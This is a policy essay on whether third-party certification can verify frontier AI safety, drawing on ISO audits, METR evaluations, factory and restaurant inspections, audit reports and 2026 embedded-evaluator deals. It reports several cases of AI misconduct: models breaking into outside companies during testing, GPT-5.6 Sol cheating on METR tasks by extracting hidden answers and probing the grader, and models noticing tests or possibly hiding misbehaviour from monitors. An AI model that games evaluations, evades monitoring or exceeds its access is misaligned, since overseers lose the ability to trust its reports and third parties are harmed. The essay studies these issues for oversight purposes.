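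Anthropic (2025) announced in January of that year that Schellman, an accredited certifier, had certified its AI management system. It called the certificate "independent validation" that it had a comprehensive framework for identifying, assessing and reducing risks, and it listed "rigorous testing and monitoring to verify systems behave as intended" among the framework's elements. The certificate covers the management system, and the standard doesn't set a score that a model must reach, so certification doesn't show that Schellman tested Anthropic's models and found them safe. Modulos, which sells software for AI governance, explains that the audit tests how a company governs AI and that a certified company can still release a weak model.

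An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate may not cover the whole company. According to AIQI's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ) about ISO/IEC 42001*, the certified "organisation" can be a single department of a larger organisation. A developer could certify the team that runs its chatbot and leave out the team that trains new models, so a careful reader would check the certificate's scope. Anthropic, for example, publishes its certificate on its website.

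About eighteen months after Anthropic announced the certificate, it discovered that its models had broken into three outside companies during testing. A company can have a sound process for finding and fixing such problems and still have one, so the break-ins don't show that Schellman made a mistake or that Anthropic had violated the standard. The certificate didn't cover how the models would behave, and readers who took it as evidence of that were mistaken.

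The standard is still useful for weeding out companies with no system at all. A software supplier that had never assigned anyone responsibility for AI risk, or considered how people might misuse its product, would have to do both before it could pass. A pass could therefore reassure a hospital choosing among unfamiliar suppliers. It is much less informative about frontier developers, which already publish frameworks describing more demanding processes.

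### Whether test results can support a pass mark

A code could avoid this weakness by setting a limit on what a model can do, such as a maximum score on a test of hacking ability. Such a limit works only if different assessors would give the same model roughly the same score. The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, reported in *Third-Party Assessments* (August 2025) that frontier capability tests had no technical standards. Assessors therefore designed their studies differently, which made the results hard to compare.

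The Frontier Model Forum warns that slight changes in the wording of a question can produce surprisingly different answers, and that a model may answer the same question differently each time. Repeating a test exactly requires a nearly identical model and full records of the first test, which assessors often can't get. If a code set the limit at 50 percent, and one careful team measured 47 percent while another measured 54, whether the developer passed would depend on which team it had hired.

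The test might also measure the wrong thing. If a model knows a lot about dangerous pathogens, that doesn't necessarily mean it could help someone build a weapon, since a microbiology student could know the same facts. Hacking exercises might likewise measure skill at puzzles rather than at real attacks. Even if every assessor got the same score, they could all be measuring something that has little to do with the danger.

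Any strict code would bind the Forum's members, so they have an interest in emphasizing how immature the science is. METR has no such interest, but it ran into a similar problem in June 2026 when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR was trying to estimate the model's "time horizon", the length of task (measured by how long a skilled person would take) that the model completes half the time, but the model kept cheating. In one task it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer, and in others it hid code in its early submissions to find out how METR would test the final one. METR (2026) detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same software.

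The result depended on how METR scored these attempts:

- If it counted them as failures, its usual practice, the time horizon was about 11.3 hours, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 5 to 40 hours.
- If it discarded them, the estimate was 71 hours, with an interval of 13 to 11,400 hours. The upper end is more than five years of full-time work.
- If it counted them as successes, the estimate was over 270 hours, far beyond the range in which METR trusts its tasks.

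Suppose a code required extra security for any model with a time horizon above 48 hours. GPT-5.6 Sol would have avoided the requirement under METR's usual rule but not under either alternative. It isn't obvious which rule is right. A model that cheats on a task might have been able to complete it without cheating, so counting such attempts as failures could understate its ability. Discarding them left METR with no data on several of its longest and most informative tasks.

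The code could specify METR's usual rule on cheating. Assessors would then be more consistent, but they would still have to detect the cheating, because undetected cheating counts as success. METR believes that the prompts and the wording of the tasks can affect how often a model cheats, so the code would have to specify those too. The more of these details the code made public, the easier it would be for a developer to train a model for the test.

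METR didn't regard any of the three figures as a robust measurement. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* compares them to readings from a scale that shows 130 pounds for a person in bare feet and over 3,000 in boots. METR still concluded that the model couldn't fully automate AI research and was below OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for self-improvement. It based this on other test scores, which OpenAI had supplied, and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. A certifier could have issued a pass on the same grounds, and readers could have mistaken this expert opinion for a measurement.

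METR's interpretation of the cheating also shows how a pass mark could backfire. METR was somewhat reassured that the model misbehaved openly, since OpenAI's monitoring had caught it and would probably catch worse. If future models misbehaved much less, METR might become more worried, because the models might have learned to avoid detection. A code that set a maximum rate of detected cheating would pass both a model that had stopped cheating and one that had learned to hide it, and it might fail a model whose developer had better monitoring.

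A pass mark is easier to justify for some requirements. An auditor can count the people with access to a model's weights, or calculate what share of copies of the weights had two approvals, and another auditor with the same records should get nearly the same number. These figures are fairly direct evidence about the risk of theft, but not about what legitimate users could do with the model.

### How a certificate ages

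Gomez and colleagues, using 2024 figures from the research group Epoch AI, estimate that major model releases are roughly 110 days apart. A certificate valid for a year could therefore span three releases.

A certificate can go out of date even if the developer changes nothing. Suppose an assessor confirms in March that a model's filters block every known method of extracting instructions for a cyberattack. In April, someone posts a new method online that the filters don't block. The certificate would still be valid and accurate as of March, but a customer who relied on it in May would wrongly believe that the filters block every known method.

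According to Gomez and colleagues, findings about a model's behavior go out of date fastest, because models and methods of attack change quickly. Findings about access controls and logging last longer, and findings about who has the authority to stop a release last longest. A single certificate covering all three would be reliable only until its findings about the model's behavior went out of date.

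ISO/IEC 42001 certifiers use periodic surveillance audits to keep certifications from going out of date, according to DQS, one such certifier. This seems reasonable for a management system, but a yearly audit would miss most changes to a frontier model. Brundage and colleagues want extra reviews around releases. Homewood and colleagues point out that if employees behave better when a review is near, this timing would encourage good behavior when the stakes are highest. Developers would probably resist, since a late review could delay a release.

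METR has come close to tying a conclusion to conditions instead of a date, as Brundage and colleagues propose. It had found that further small improvements to models like GPT-5 were unlikely to pose certain serious risks, such as a model copying itself beyond human control. When OpenAI built GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR checked whether that finding still applied. It found no important changes in what the model could access, how it was built or what its training rewarded, and estimated the model's time horizon at 2 hours and 42 minutes, in line with the trend. METR's view of later models again depended on trends continuing.

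Conditions like these seem better than a fixed expiry date, but outsiders can't see whether a developer has started rewarding different behavior in training. Someone would have to require the developer to tell the assessor or let the assessor check. The assessor would also need a rule for which changes matter, since nobody could repeat a full assessment after every weekly change to a model's weights.

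### The Karachi factory fire

On August 20, 2012, the Italian certifier RINA issued a certificate to Ali Enterprises, a garment factory in Karachi, according to Social Accountability International's *Q & A* (2012). Social Accountability International is the nonprofit behind SA8000, a standard for working conditions. *Inspectors Certified Pakistani Factory as Safe Before Disaster* (Walsh and Greenhouse, 2012) reported that the certificate meant the factory had met international standards in nine areas, including health and safety.

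The factory burned on September 11. The fire killed 286 people, according to Clean Clothes Campaign's *Fire kills 286*. Many workers died behind locked exit doors, according to Pakistan Today's *Inspectors certified factory as safe before disaster*. The locked exits made the factory unsafe, whatever started the fire.

RINA maintains that the factory complied with SA8000 when auditors visited, about two months before the fire, and that conditions changed substantially afterwards. If so, the certificate relied on evidence that was more than a month old when RINA issued it, and it was badly out of date within weeks. Compliance on fire exits can easily lapse this way, because a manager can lock a door in seconds.

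A former worker gave a different account to the Clean Clothes Campaign, which campaigns for garment workers. He said that the factory put up fire extinguishers only on the days when auditors came. If he was right, the factory was unsafe all along and staged its compliance for the inspection. The way auditors worked may have made this easier. Zaheer (2012), in *Italy-based firm under fire for Karachi factory disaster*, writes that SA8000 certification follows an audit of a company's policies, procedures and documentation. Such an audit could miss locked fire exits at a factory with an excellent written policy on them.

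AI assessors also have to worry that the model itself may behave better because it is being tested. METR had this worry about Claude Opus 4, and later found that GPT-5.6 Sol showed substantial awareness of its situation and reasoned about the test environment. Unannounced visits would help catch a factory manager who hangs up extinguishers for the auditors, but assessors of a model would need tests that it couldn't distinguish from ordinary use, or records of what it did when nobody was testing it.

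The factory's main customer, the German retailer KiK, relied on outside inspections. In Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Factory Fire in Karachi*, KiK says that an independent auditor examined the factory four times, most recently in December 2011, until no fire-safety findings remained, and that it then placed its orders in good faith. Critics argue in the Centre's *Pakistan* that neither the owners nor KiK had an incentive to improve safety, because the factory was certified. The SA8000 certificate was only three weeks old, so it can't explain years of neglect, but KiK's earlier clean audits might also have removed the incentive to improve.

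One factory can't show how often certificates fail, and many certified factories presumably do have working exits. But a locked fire door is a far simpler hazard than anything an AI certifier would look for. If someone had published a report saying the exits were open, the people who worked behind those doors every day could have contradicted it, provided they saw it and felt safe enough to speak. The certificate covered nine areas of working conditions and gave them no specific claim about the exits to dispute.

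### When a modest code is enough

Defenders of certification can reply that every code is imperfect, and that a modest one, honestly checked, is better than a long report nobody has verified. Suppose a code requires two approvals for every copy of the weights, complete access logs, and a yearly break-in attempt by hackers who are allowed to try bribery. A certifier examines the logs, watches the attempt and issues a pass. Another developer publishes a hundred pages claiming the same protections, and nobody checks. A bank choosing between them would have good reason to trust the certified developer's security more.

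The reply works well here because the requirements bear directly on theft, the certifier can check them by inspecting records and trying to break in, and the answers probably won't change much within a few months. It works badly for a claim that a model can't help with biological weapons or wouldn't deceive its developer, because assessors don't yet agree on how to measure those things and the next version of the model may differ. An honest certifier could confirm that the developer ran the tests the code requires, but the bank still wouldn't know how dangerous the model was.

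Unverified reports are also more believable on some points than others. A developer has a motive to exaggerate its security, so readers are right to want those claims checked, but it has little reason to invent bad news about itself. If the developer in the power-grid example published its test results, readers could reasonably believe without outside confirmation that its model can plan most of an attack. A verified certificate showing that the developer had tested the model and informed the chief executive would be much less useful to them.

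The reply is strongest for developers that would otherwise publish nothing. SB 53's main duties don't apply to a startup with modest revenue, and a customer who has only the company's marketing to go on would learn something from even a simple certificate. But Homewood and colleagues warn that some of a review's costs are fixed regardless of its scope, so the companies whose customers would gain most may be the least able to afford one. For a large developer that already publishes detailed reports and can face penalties for false statements in them, a certificate would be an improvement only if it added to the reports.

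Customers also have to keep looking for dangers that the code leaves out. KiK might have sent its own staff to check the doors if it hadn't received reassuring audits. An AI certifier could reduce the risk that customers stop looking by listing on the certificate the main dangers it didn't examine. A power company that read "we did not test whether this model can help attackers" would know to ask someone who had tested for that.

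## What a short statement leaves out

A developer that passes an examination could announce that it passed and keep the details private. One economic theory suggests that this wouldn't matter much, because developers with good results would want to publish them anyway. Another suggests that a certifier can make more money by revealing very little. Financial auditing and restaurant inspection offer some evidence of what people learn from a short statement and when they need more detail.

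### Why silence might count as bad news

In 1981, the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each argued that sellers who know the quality of their products will disclose it voluntarily. For example, five AI developers might each hire hackers to make five attempts at stealing their model weights. The best developer stops all five attempts, the next stops four, and so on down to the worst, which stops one. Customers know this range but not which developer is which, and they will pay each developer $1 million for every attempt they expect it to have stopped.

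If nobody publishes a result, customers expect a result of 3 from everyone, and each developer earns $3 million. The best developer can earn $5 million by publishing. Once it does, the average among the four silent developers falls to 2.5, so the second-best publishes to earn $4 million instead of $2.5 million. The average then falls to 2, and the third developer publishes, followed by the fourth. The last gains nothing by publishing, but customers can work out its result anyway.

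Economists call this process unraveling. If it happened in AI safety, readers would assume that a developer had barely passed when it showed a certificate but withheld its test results, so no law would need to require disclosure.

Dranove and Jin (2010), in *Quality Disclosure and Certification*, a review of research on the subject, list the assumptions behind this result. The main ones are that:

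- quality is a single, well-defined scale;
- sellers know their own quality completely, and buyers don't;
- sellers can disclose their quality at no cost;
- competing sellers don't act strategically toward one another;
- buyers all have the same preferences and will pay for any improvement;
- buyers know the range of quality on the market and draw the right conclusion from silence.

These assumptions fit frontier AI poorly. A developer might guard its weights well but test poorly for biological risks, so customers couldn't rank it on one scale. Developers also don't know everything about their own safety. Anthropic, for example, discovered break-ins by its models months after they happened. And many customers have little reason to pay for protection against a catastrophe that would mostly harm other people.

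Disclosure can also cost a developer money by helping thieves or competitors. Suppose publishing costs each of the five developers $1.2 million. The best two still publish, but the third stays silent because it would earn $2 million that way and only $1.8 million, after the cost, by publishing. Customers then can't distinguish a mediocre developer that reasonably fears thieves from one that stopped only one attempt.

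Buyers may also not notice that anything is missing. Dranove and Jin point out that restaurants usually kept their hygiene reports private until regulations required disclosure. But a company that must publish every finding may look for fewer problems. A drug company, for example, might run fewer studies of side effects. An AI developer could likewise skip a test to avoid an awkward result, unless a code required the test.

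### How a certifier can profit by revealing little

Now suppose that publishing is free again, but customers won't believe a result unless a certifier confirms it, and there is only one certifier. It passes all five developers and reveals nothing else. Customers learn nothing new from the certificates. They already know that the five developers stopped three attempts on average, so they pay each one $3 million. They would assume that a developer without a certificate was the worst of the five and pay it only $1 million. Each developer will therefore pay up to $2 million for a certificate, and the certifier can collect $10 million in total.

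If the certifier published exact scores, the weakest developers wouldn't pay to advertise theirs. It could collect at most $4.5 million with a single fee for everyone, by charging the top three developers $1.5 million each.

Lizzeri (1999), in *Information Revelation and Certification Intermediaries*, proved a more general version of this result. Under certain conditions, a certifier without competitors does best by revealing only whether quality is above some minimum standard, and can still capture much of the value of the trade. Competition among certifiers can lead them to reveal everything. Dranove and Jin are less hopeful about competition in practice, because sellers can shop around for a favorable rating.

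A vague certificate also weakens the incentive to improve. In the example, a developer that stopped one attempt earns as much as one that stopped five, so it has no reason to spend money on better security. *Strategic Certification and Provision of Quality* (Albano and Lizzeri, 2001) finds that sellers who choose the quality of their products offer higher quality with a certifier than without one, but lower quality than they would if buyers knew everything.

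These models describe profit-maximizing certifiers. METR, which takes no fees from developers, has no such reason to be vague. But product labels do fit the pattern. *Coarse Grades* points out that the voluntary Energy Star label shows only that a product met a standard for low energy use, whereas the EnergyGuide label, compulsory on large appliances in the United States, gives energy use and expected cost. Buyers who want that much detail may need a law that requires it.

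### Two certifiers with identical certificates

A pass is also hard to interpret without knowing how strict the certifier is. Suppose 70 percent of developers comply with a code, and every certifier passes 95 percent of those that do. A strict certifier also passes 10 percent of the developers that don't comply, while a lenient one passes 70 percent of them. The table shows the results if each certifier examines 1,000 developers.

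| | Strict certifier | Lenient certifier |
|---|---|---|
| Compliant developers that pass, out of 700 | 665 | 665 |
| Noncompliant developers that pass, out of 300 | 30 | 210 |
| Total passes | 695 | 875 |
| Chance that a developer with a pass complies | 96% | 76% |

Readers would have put the chance of compliance at 70 percent before seeing any certificate. A pass from the strict certifier raises it to 96 percent, but a pass from the lenient one raises it only to 76 percent. If the two certificates look alike and readers can't tell which certifier is strict, their best estimate is about 85 percent for both. That gives too little credit to a developer that chose the strict certifier and too much to one that chose the lenient certifier.

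The answer also depends on how common compliance is. If only 30 percent of developers comply, a pass from the strict certifier means an 80 percent chance of compliance. A pass from the lenient one means a 37 percent chance, so most developers that pass the lenient certifier don't comply.

Certifiers could help by publishing the share of applicants they reject, but that share depends on how many applicants comply as well as on how strict the certifier is. In the table, the strict certifier passes about 70 percent of applicants and the lenient one about 88 percent. If 90 percent of its applicants were compliant, a strict certifier would pass about 87 percent, almost the same as the lenient one.

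Readers need a measurement of how often a certifier passes developers it should fail. Researchers in Gujarat learned how many violations the auditors had missed only by having other people repeat the measurements. An AI certifier could submit to similar checks and publish its error rate. The certificate could then stay short, because readers would have some idea of how reliable it was.

### What investors learned from longer audit reports

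A company's auditor usually signs a standard opinion that the accounts comply with accounting rules. Most companies on large stock markets receive the same clean opinion, so investors can't use it to tell careful accounts from ones that barely passed. But investors also get the accounts, which set out revenue, debts and the assumptions behind the figures, and the opinion gives them a reason to believe those accounts. A developer that published only a certificate would be like a company that published the auditor's opinion without the accounts.

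After the 2008 financial crisis, regulators decided that investors should hear more from auditors. Starting in 2013, auditors of large British companies had to describe the risks of serious error that had most affected their work. These were later named "key audit matters" under international standards and "critical audit matters" in the United States. For example, an auditor might explain that a builder's revenue depends on estimates of how much of each contract is finished, and describe its checks of those estimates.

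Gutierrez, Minutti-Meza and colleagues (2018), in *Consequences of adopting an expanded auditor’s report in the United Kingdom*, tested whether investors learned anything from the longer reports. They compared companies that had to switch with companies on London's market for smaller firms, which didn't yet have to. They measured how much share prices moved and how many shares changed hands when annual reports came out, over the two years before and the two years after the change. If the longer reports had contained new information, investors should have reacted more strongly to the companies that switched, but the researchers found no evidence that they did. They also found no change in audit quality.

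*Why are expanded audit reports not informative to investors?* (Lennox, Schmidt and Thompson, 2022) examines why share prices didn't respond, either at first or later, to the risks auditors described. The risks were relevant to the companies' accounts, and the best explanation was that investors already knew about them. The researchers found the vast majority of the risks in earlier annual reports, earnings announcements and conference calls. They calculated that they would probably have detected a price change as small as 0.19 percent for each additional risk, so they are unlikely to have missed an important effect.

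Britain extended the rule to the smaller companies' market in 2017. *The consequences of expanded audit reports for small and risky companies* (Gutierrez, Minutti-Meza and colleagues, 2025) again found negligible benefits, even though investors in small companies start with less information and so might gain more from longer audit reports. In the United States, a 2023 study found that critical audit matters generally gave investors no new information, according to the American Accounting Association's *Summary of Paper*. But investors reacted negatively to unexpected ones, and companies revised the footnotes to their accounts in anticipation of what their auditors would disclose.

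Some studies have found larger effects. *The art of conversation* (Minutti-Meza, 2021), a lecture on this research, describes one that found British companies' financial reporting improved after 2013. Minutti-Meza and his co-authors couldn't reproduce some of that study's results, though he isn't a neutral judge because he is a party to the dispute. The lecture also describes a laboratory experiment in which people who read a critical audit matter were more likely to change an investment decision than people who read the same information elsewhere in the annual report. An auditor's signature may therefore make people take a warning more seriously, even when the company has already published it.

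Investors in this research seem to have ignored the auditors' additions because they had already read about the risks in the companies' own reports. If an AI developer replaced its safety report with a certificate, readers would have no such report, and an assessor's details would be new to them. A developer who cited this research to argue that readers need only a pass would be overlooking that difference.

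The longer reports were also a weak test of what auditors could reveal. International standards discourage auditors from being the first to disclose information about a company, and they leave much to the auditor's judgment. In 2019, according to Minutti-Meza, Unilever's auditor listed two critical audit matters under American rules and five key audit matters under international ones, in reports covering the same year. British investors told the Financial Reporting Council, for its review *Extended auditor's reports*, that they wanted to know more about management's assumptions and the benchmarks auditors used. Many were also disappointed that auditors rarely explained why the risks they reported had changed from the previous year.

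A list of risks can tell readers very little, as the audit of the construction company Carillion shows. In its report on the 2016 accounts, KPMG named contract revenue and goodwill (what a company pays for other businesses above the value of their identifiable assets) among its key audit matters. Irregularities were later alleged in both areas. Carillion revealed severe financial problems in 2017 and collapsed in 2018. Minutti-Meza thinks KPMG's wording was unlikely to make investors question the company's estimates. An AI assessor that listed "theft of model weights" as a key risk would be similarly unhelpful unless it also told readers how far hackers hired to attempt the theft got.

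### Los Angeles restaurant grades

In November 1997, a Los Angeles television station broadcast hidden-camera footage of unsanitary restaurant kitchens. A month later, the county voted to make restaurants display their hygiene grades, and its inspectors began issuing window cards in January 1998. Diners could use the A, B or C grade without knowing details such as refrigerator temperatures.

*The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (Jin and Leslie, 2003) studied the effects of restaurant hygiene grade cards, using inspection results and tax records for 13,544 restaurants, along with hospital admissions. It estimated that the cards raised inspection scores by about 5 percent. Revenue was unrelated to hygiene scores before the cards, but afterward restaurants with an A took in about 5 percent more than those with a B.

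Inspectors might have become more generous, so Jin and Leslie also looked at illness and found that the cards reduced hospital admissions for food-related illness by 20 percent. Hygiene improved almost as much in cities that were slow to make display compulsory. This fits the unraveling theory, since a restaurant with an A had a reason to display it and diners could be suspicious of an empty window. Jin and Leslie caution that restaurants in those cities may have expected display to become compulsory.

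The illness finding is now in serious doubt. Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019), in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, collected hospital data for 1983 to 2009, whereas the original study had used only 1995 to 1999. They found that the largest salmonella outbreak in California's history had hit Southern California before the cards appeared, and that hospital admissions in Los Angeles had been falling since a peak in 1994. When they applied the original method to other southern counties, which hadn't changed their grading, they found nearly the same apparent effect.

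In a published reply, Jin and Leslie (2019) maintained that illness fell in Los Angeles compared with the rest of California. They acknowledged that the fall was not statistically significant when they compared the county only with the rest of Southern California, which seems the fairer comparison because the outbreak affected the whole region. Other cities may have done better. *Letter grades for restaurants helped reduce salmonella illnesses in New York City* (Food Safety News, 2018) reports on a later study that found a benefit there.

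Ho and his colleagues didn't re-examine the findings on scores and revenue, so there is still good evidence that diners noticed the grades, but it is less clear that the food became safer. The share of Los Angeles restaurants with an A rose from 58 percent when the program began to 83 percent by 2003, according to the Transparency Policy Project. Cleaner kitchens or lenient inspectors could explain the increase, and Jin and Leslie had relied on the illness data to rule out leniency.

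Even if the cards worked as well as Jin and Leslie believed, AI certificates would lack some of the cards' advantages. Public employees inspected every restaurant about twice a year, mostly at random times, and a restaurant couldn't hire a friendlier inspector. The grades also had three levels. With a pass-or-fail card, diners couldn't have told an A from a passing B, and restaurants with a B would have had less reason to improve.

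Simple grades can also encourage companies to manipulate them. Dranove and Jin describe hospital report cards that led doctors and hospitals to avoid the sickest patients, whose deaths would have lowered their scores. A developer whose grade depended on how often its model gave dangerous answers might train the model to refuse harmless medical questions along with dangerous ones.

### The audit expectation gap

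Readers also tend to overestimate what an examiner did. Accountants call this the audit expectation gap, the difference between what people believe an auditor is responsible for and what the auditor has agreed to do. Minutti-Meza describes studies using focus groups, interviews and an experiment that found a substantial gap between auditors' views of an audit and those of the people who use audit reports. Readers can easily tell a clean opinion from a qualified one, but they are often confused about how the auditor worked and how much assurance the opinion provides.

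The financial crisis made it hard to ignore the gap between what auditing standards required and what people expected of auditors. Tony Cates, then head of audit at KPMG in Britain, said that auditors had almost always complied with the standards, but that investors and the public had expected more, according to PoliticsHome's *KPMG announces radical new approach to its audit reports*.

When METR was part of the Alignment Research Center (ARC), it tested early versions of OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude, and some people concluded that it had audited them. METR corrected them in an undated post on the Alignment Forum: "We should not be considered to have ‘audited’ GPT-4 or Claude." It called the work informal pilots or research collaborations and said that it had not provided meaningful oversight. METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, so it had no right to share its findings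 outside the companies. There was also no formal expectation that the companies would use the findings to decide whether to release the models.

METR also lacked the access it needed for a proper evaluation. OpenAI's system card for GPT-4 acknowledged that the testers couldn't fine-tune the model (train it further) and never had the version OpenAI released. It said that reliably judging whether the model had certain dangerous abilities would require testers to have access to both fine-tuning and the released version.

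People misunderstood METR's role even though OpenAI had published these limits, so more detail doesn't always close the expectation gap. But readers could look up what the testing covered. If OpenAI had announced only that an independent organization had tested GPT-4, outsiders wouldn't have known that the testers never saw the final version unless OpenAI or METR later chose to tell them. METR has since reviewed Anthropic's safety arguments in much more depth, but a reader told only "reviewed by METR" both times wouldn't have known that.

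### Who can rely on a short statement

Customers with a simple decision have the best case for relying on a certificate. A small company choosing a writing assistant mostly wants to know that the supplier protects the company's documents. If the code covers that and the certifier has a record of catching violations, a pass is probably enough. A hospital that plans to connect a model to patient records needs to know which tests the model failed and whether the tested version is the one it will use. It can ask for a confidential report, like a SOC 2 report, and choose another supplier if the developer refuses.

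To set a premium, an insurer needs to know how likely a loss is and how large it could be. Two developers might both pass a code even though one stopped five attempts to steal its weights and the other stopped three, and the second should presumably pay more. Lenders face a similar problem. Minutti-Meza describes a British study in which companies with fewer risks in their audit reports got somewhat better loan terms. A certificate could help an insurer decide which developers to consider, but the insurer would need the findings, at least in confidence, to set a premium.

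Regulators can use certificates to see which developers have met a requirement and which are late. That is enough for routine record-keeping, but they need the full findings to decide whether to delay a release or revoke a certifier's license.

A statement that a model passed an assessment is least useful to researchers. Without a reasonably full account of the assessor's method, they can't repeat a test or tell whether a surprising result comes from the model or from a mistake in the test.

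A short statement from a reliable assessor would suit most members of the public. But diners can avoid a restaurant with a C for hygiene, while someone whose hospital loses power in an AI-assisted cyberattack may never have used the model or had a chance to refuse it. She can still vote, complain to a regulator or support a stricter law if she knows there is a problem, but she depends on journalists and researchers who can read the details to warn her if the certifier is too lenient.

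## What outside assessors could publish in the trials of 2026

Before 2026, people could only guess how much an assessor could publish after reading a developer's secrets. Several trials at Anthropic and OpenAI that year began to provide evidence. On September 12, Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to hosting embedded evaluators, and Sam Altman promised "employee-like access" at OpenAI the same day. In *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo Research welcomed the pledges but warned that embedded evaluations "may not amount to much" if evaluators lacked access or resources, or if developers gave their findings little weight.

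Assessors had less freedom in 2025. OpenAI gave METR, Apollo and others early versions of its o3 model that year. It then reported their findings in its own system cards "where possible and relevant", according to its answers in Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025). METR got better terms in early 2026 for its public report on AI agents at four companies. It also wrote a private report for each company. The companies could decide what non-public evidence METR disclosed but had no editorial control, according to METR's posts in backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*.

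### Three weeks inside OpenAI

METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to OpenAI from July 21 to August 11, 2026, to test how the company monitors its own AI agents. The researchers could read internal code and documentation and talk to some technical staff, according to a Reuters report on CNA. They worked on OpenAI devices that never left the premises, and OpenAI staff accompanied them on site.

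OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary on October 22, more than ten weeks after the visit ended. OpenAI had the right to redact sensitive information, and unlike in some earlier evaluations, the assessors couldn't independently disclose the redactions. METR said that OpenAI had redacted some of the findings, according to *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal story in Hindustan Times. But the assessors presumably weren't free to tell readers which findings OpenAI had removed or how much they mattered.

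OpenAI had a good reason to keep some of the 61 pages private, since a detailed account of gaps in a monitoring system could help someone get past it. That reason should weaken once the company closes the gaps. OpenAI told the assessors that it had fixed everything affecting the safeguards it was using, but they hadn't verified this. If they had, they might have been able to publish more. According to UA.News' *Evaluators find OpenAI monitoring system vulnerabilities*, METR and Redwood said that the pilot wasn't meant to provide full public transparency about the system and that they expected future evaluations to be more open.

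The restriction on discussing redactions is harder to defend. If the summary had stated that OpenAI removed four paragraphs about how it records agents' actions, readers would have known where the summary was incomplete, and an attacker would have learned almost nothing. Readers could learn about such gaps when METR reviewed Anthropic's risk reports.

### Anthropic's agreement with METR

CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, also from Reuters, describes broader terms that Anthropic announced a week before that summary came out. Six METR employees have company hardware, office space and access to internal systems roughly equivalent to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic can't veto what they publish about risks, incidents or its practices, but it can require narrowly defined redactions. If METR thinks a redaction goes too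 far, it can say so publicly without revealing the redacted text.

Anthropic wants to be accountable without publishing everything, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*. It thinks some information would help people with bad intentions, and it regards details of training and computing power as trade secrets. It hopes that showing assessors such information will bring their knowledge of its models closer to its own. It compares the assessors to the examiners regulators place inside large banks, but concedes that the parallel is imperfect. One difference is that a bank can't choose its examiners.

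The assessors still can't see customer data, legally privileged material or the architecture of Anthropic's models (their internal design). Anthropic worries that the architecture could leak because the assessors may also work for other companies, but it says it will generally try to share architectural details, after internal approval, when the stakes justify it.

*Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*, CNA's copy of an earlier version of the Reuters story, said Anthropic could redact customer data, privileged material and some architectural details. If METR has read a passage about a model's architecture that Anthropic removes from the public report, it can judge whether the removal misleads readers. Otherwise, it can only report that it lacked access.

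Both sides have taken precautions against leaks. METR's team at Anthropic does not share its work with METR colleagues, including those who work with Anthropic on other projects. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality. At the strictest level, the few researchers involved refer to an unreleased model only by a codename. Developers still have some reason to worry, because METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen a key to its account for public models and later probed its systems, though METR believes they reached nothing sensitive.

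### Weaker terms for other assessors

Only METR has this much access to Anthropic. The company is developing three tiers of access for outside evaluators. Evaluators in the first tier conduct narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those in the second see more and can publish without approval, subject to redactions they can publicly challenge. Those in the third also get employee-like access.

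SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is in the first tier. It published a pilot review of an earlier Anthropic risk report and is now reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the August 2026 report. Anthropic says that after this review it will consider giving SecureBio more access and more freedom to publish. Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture, is discussing work that would include adversarial testing and checks on whether models behave as intended.

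Careless publication could probably do the most harm when the subject is biological weapons, so Anthropic has a good reason to read SecureBio's review first. But the right to approve it also lets Anthropic block a harmless sentence, such as "we found the evidence for this safeguard unconvincing". Anthropic could protect dangerous details with the narrow redactions it accepts for METR.

### METR's report on the pace of Anthropic's research

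METR published a review on November 5 that shows what such redactions look like. It had studied about eleven weeks of Anthropic's internal data, from mid-August to late October, and interviewed employees. The work began before the embedded arrangement and was separate from it, but METR had similarly deep access, including to test scores for unreleased models.

METR's main conclusion was that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks around twice as fast as a year earlier, and that AI itself was a large part of the reason. On benchmarks, Anthropic appeared to have made as much progress in one year as in the previous two. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports that Anthropic's redactions limited how METR could communicate more detailed estimates, and that METR's researchers disagreed on some points.

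Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who oversees its safety policy, defended the redactions in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). "We redacted a lot," he wrote, and accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check. He thought revealing what drives the speedup would give away commercial secrets and show other developers how to go faster, which would worsen the danger that worried METR.

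A list of techniques that double the speed of AI research could well be dangerous to publish. It would also be very valuable to Anthropic's competitors, so readers can't tell how much of the secrecy was meant to protect the public. The case for secrecy is weaker for METR's numerical estimates. Speedups of 1.6 and 2.4 times both count as "around twice", but they imply very different amounts of time to prepare, and a competitor couldn't learn from either figure how Anthropic did it.

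METR nevertheless published a conclusion that many people outside Anthropic wanted to know, and the company's co-founder agreed with much of it. This wasn't a severe test of Anthropic's tolerance for bad news, though, because the company was about to sell shares to the public and some investors would presumably like to hear that its research had accelerated.

### OpenAI's four agreements

OpenAI announced its own embedded assessors on November 16 in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It promised them access to "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", including source code, training data and versions of models saved partway through training.

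Apollo Research will study whether models try to undermine the measures that keep them under human control. METR will mainly look for misbehavior that OpenAI's own tests and monitors may have missed. It can set its own priorities, but only within OpenAI's largest training run so far to use reinforcement learning, a method that rewards a model for successful behavior. METR will also test whether OpenAI's monitoring systems recognize misbehavior, though the two were still discussing the scope of that work, according to Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos* (2026).

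Transluce will examine whether the safety tests OpenAI runs after training are good enough. In 2027 it also plans to study how OpenAI uses the results to decide whether a model is ready for release. The 2027 study could be especially useful to the public, because a developer can run excellent tests and then ignore the results.

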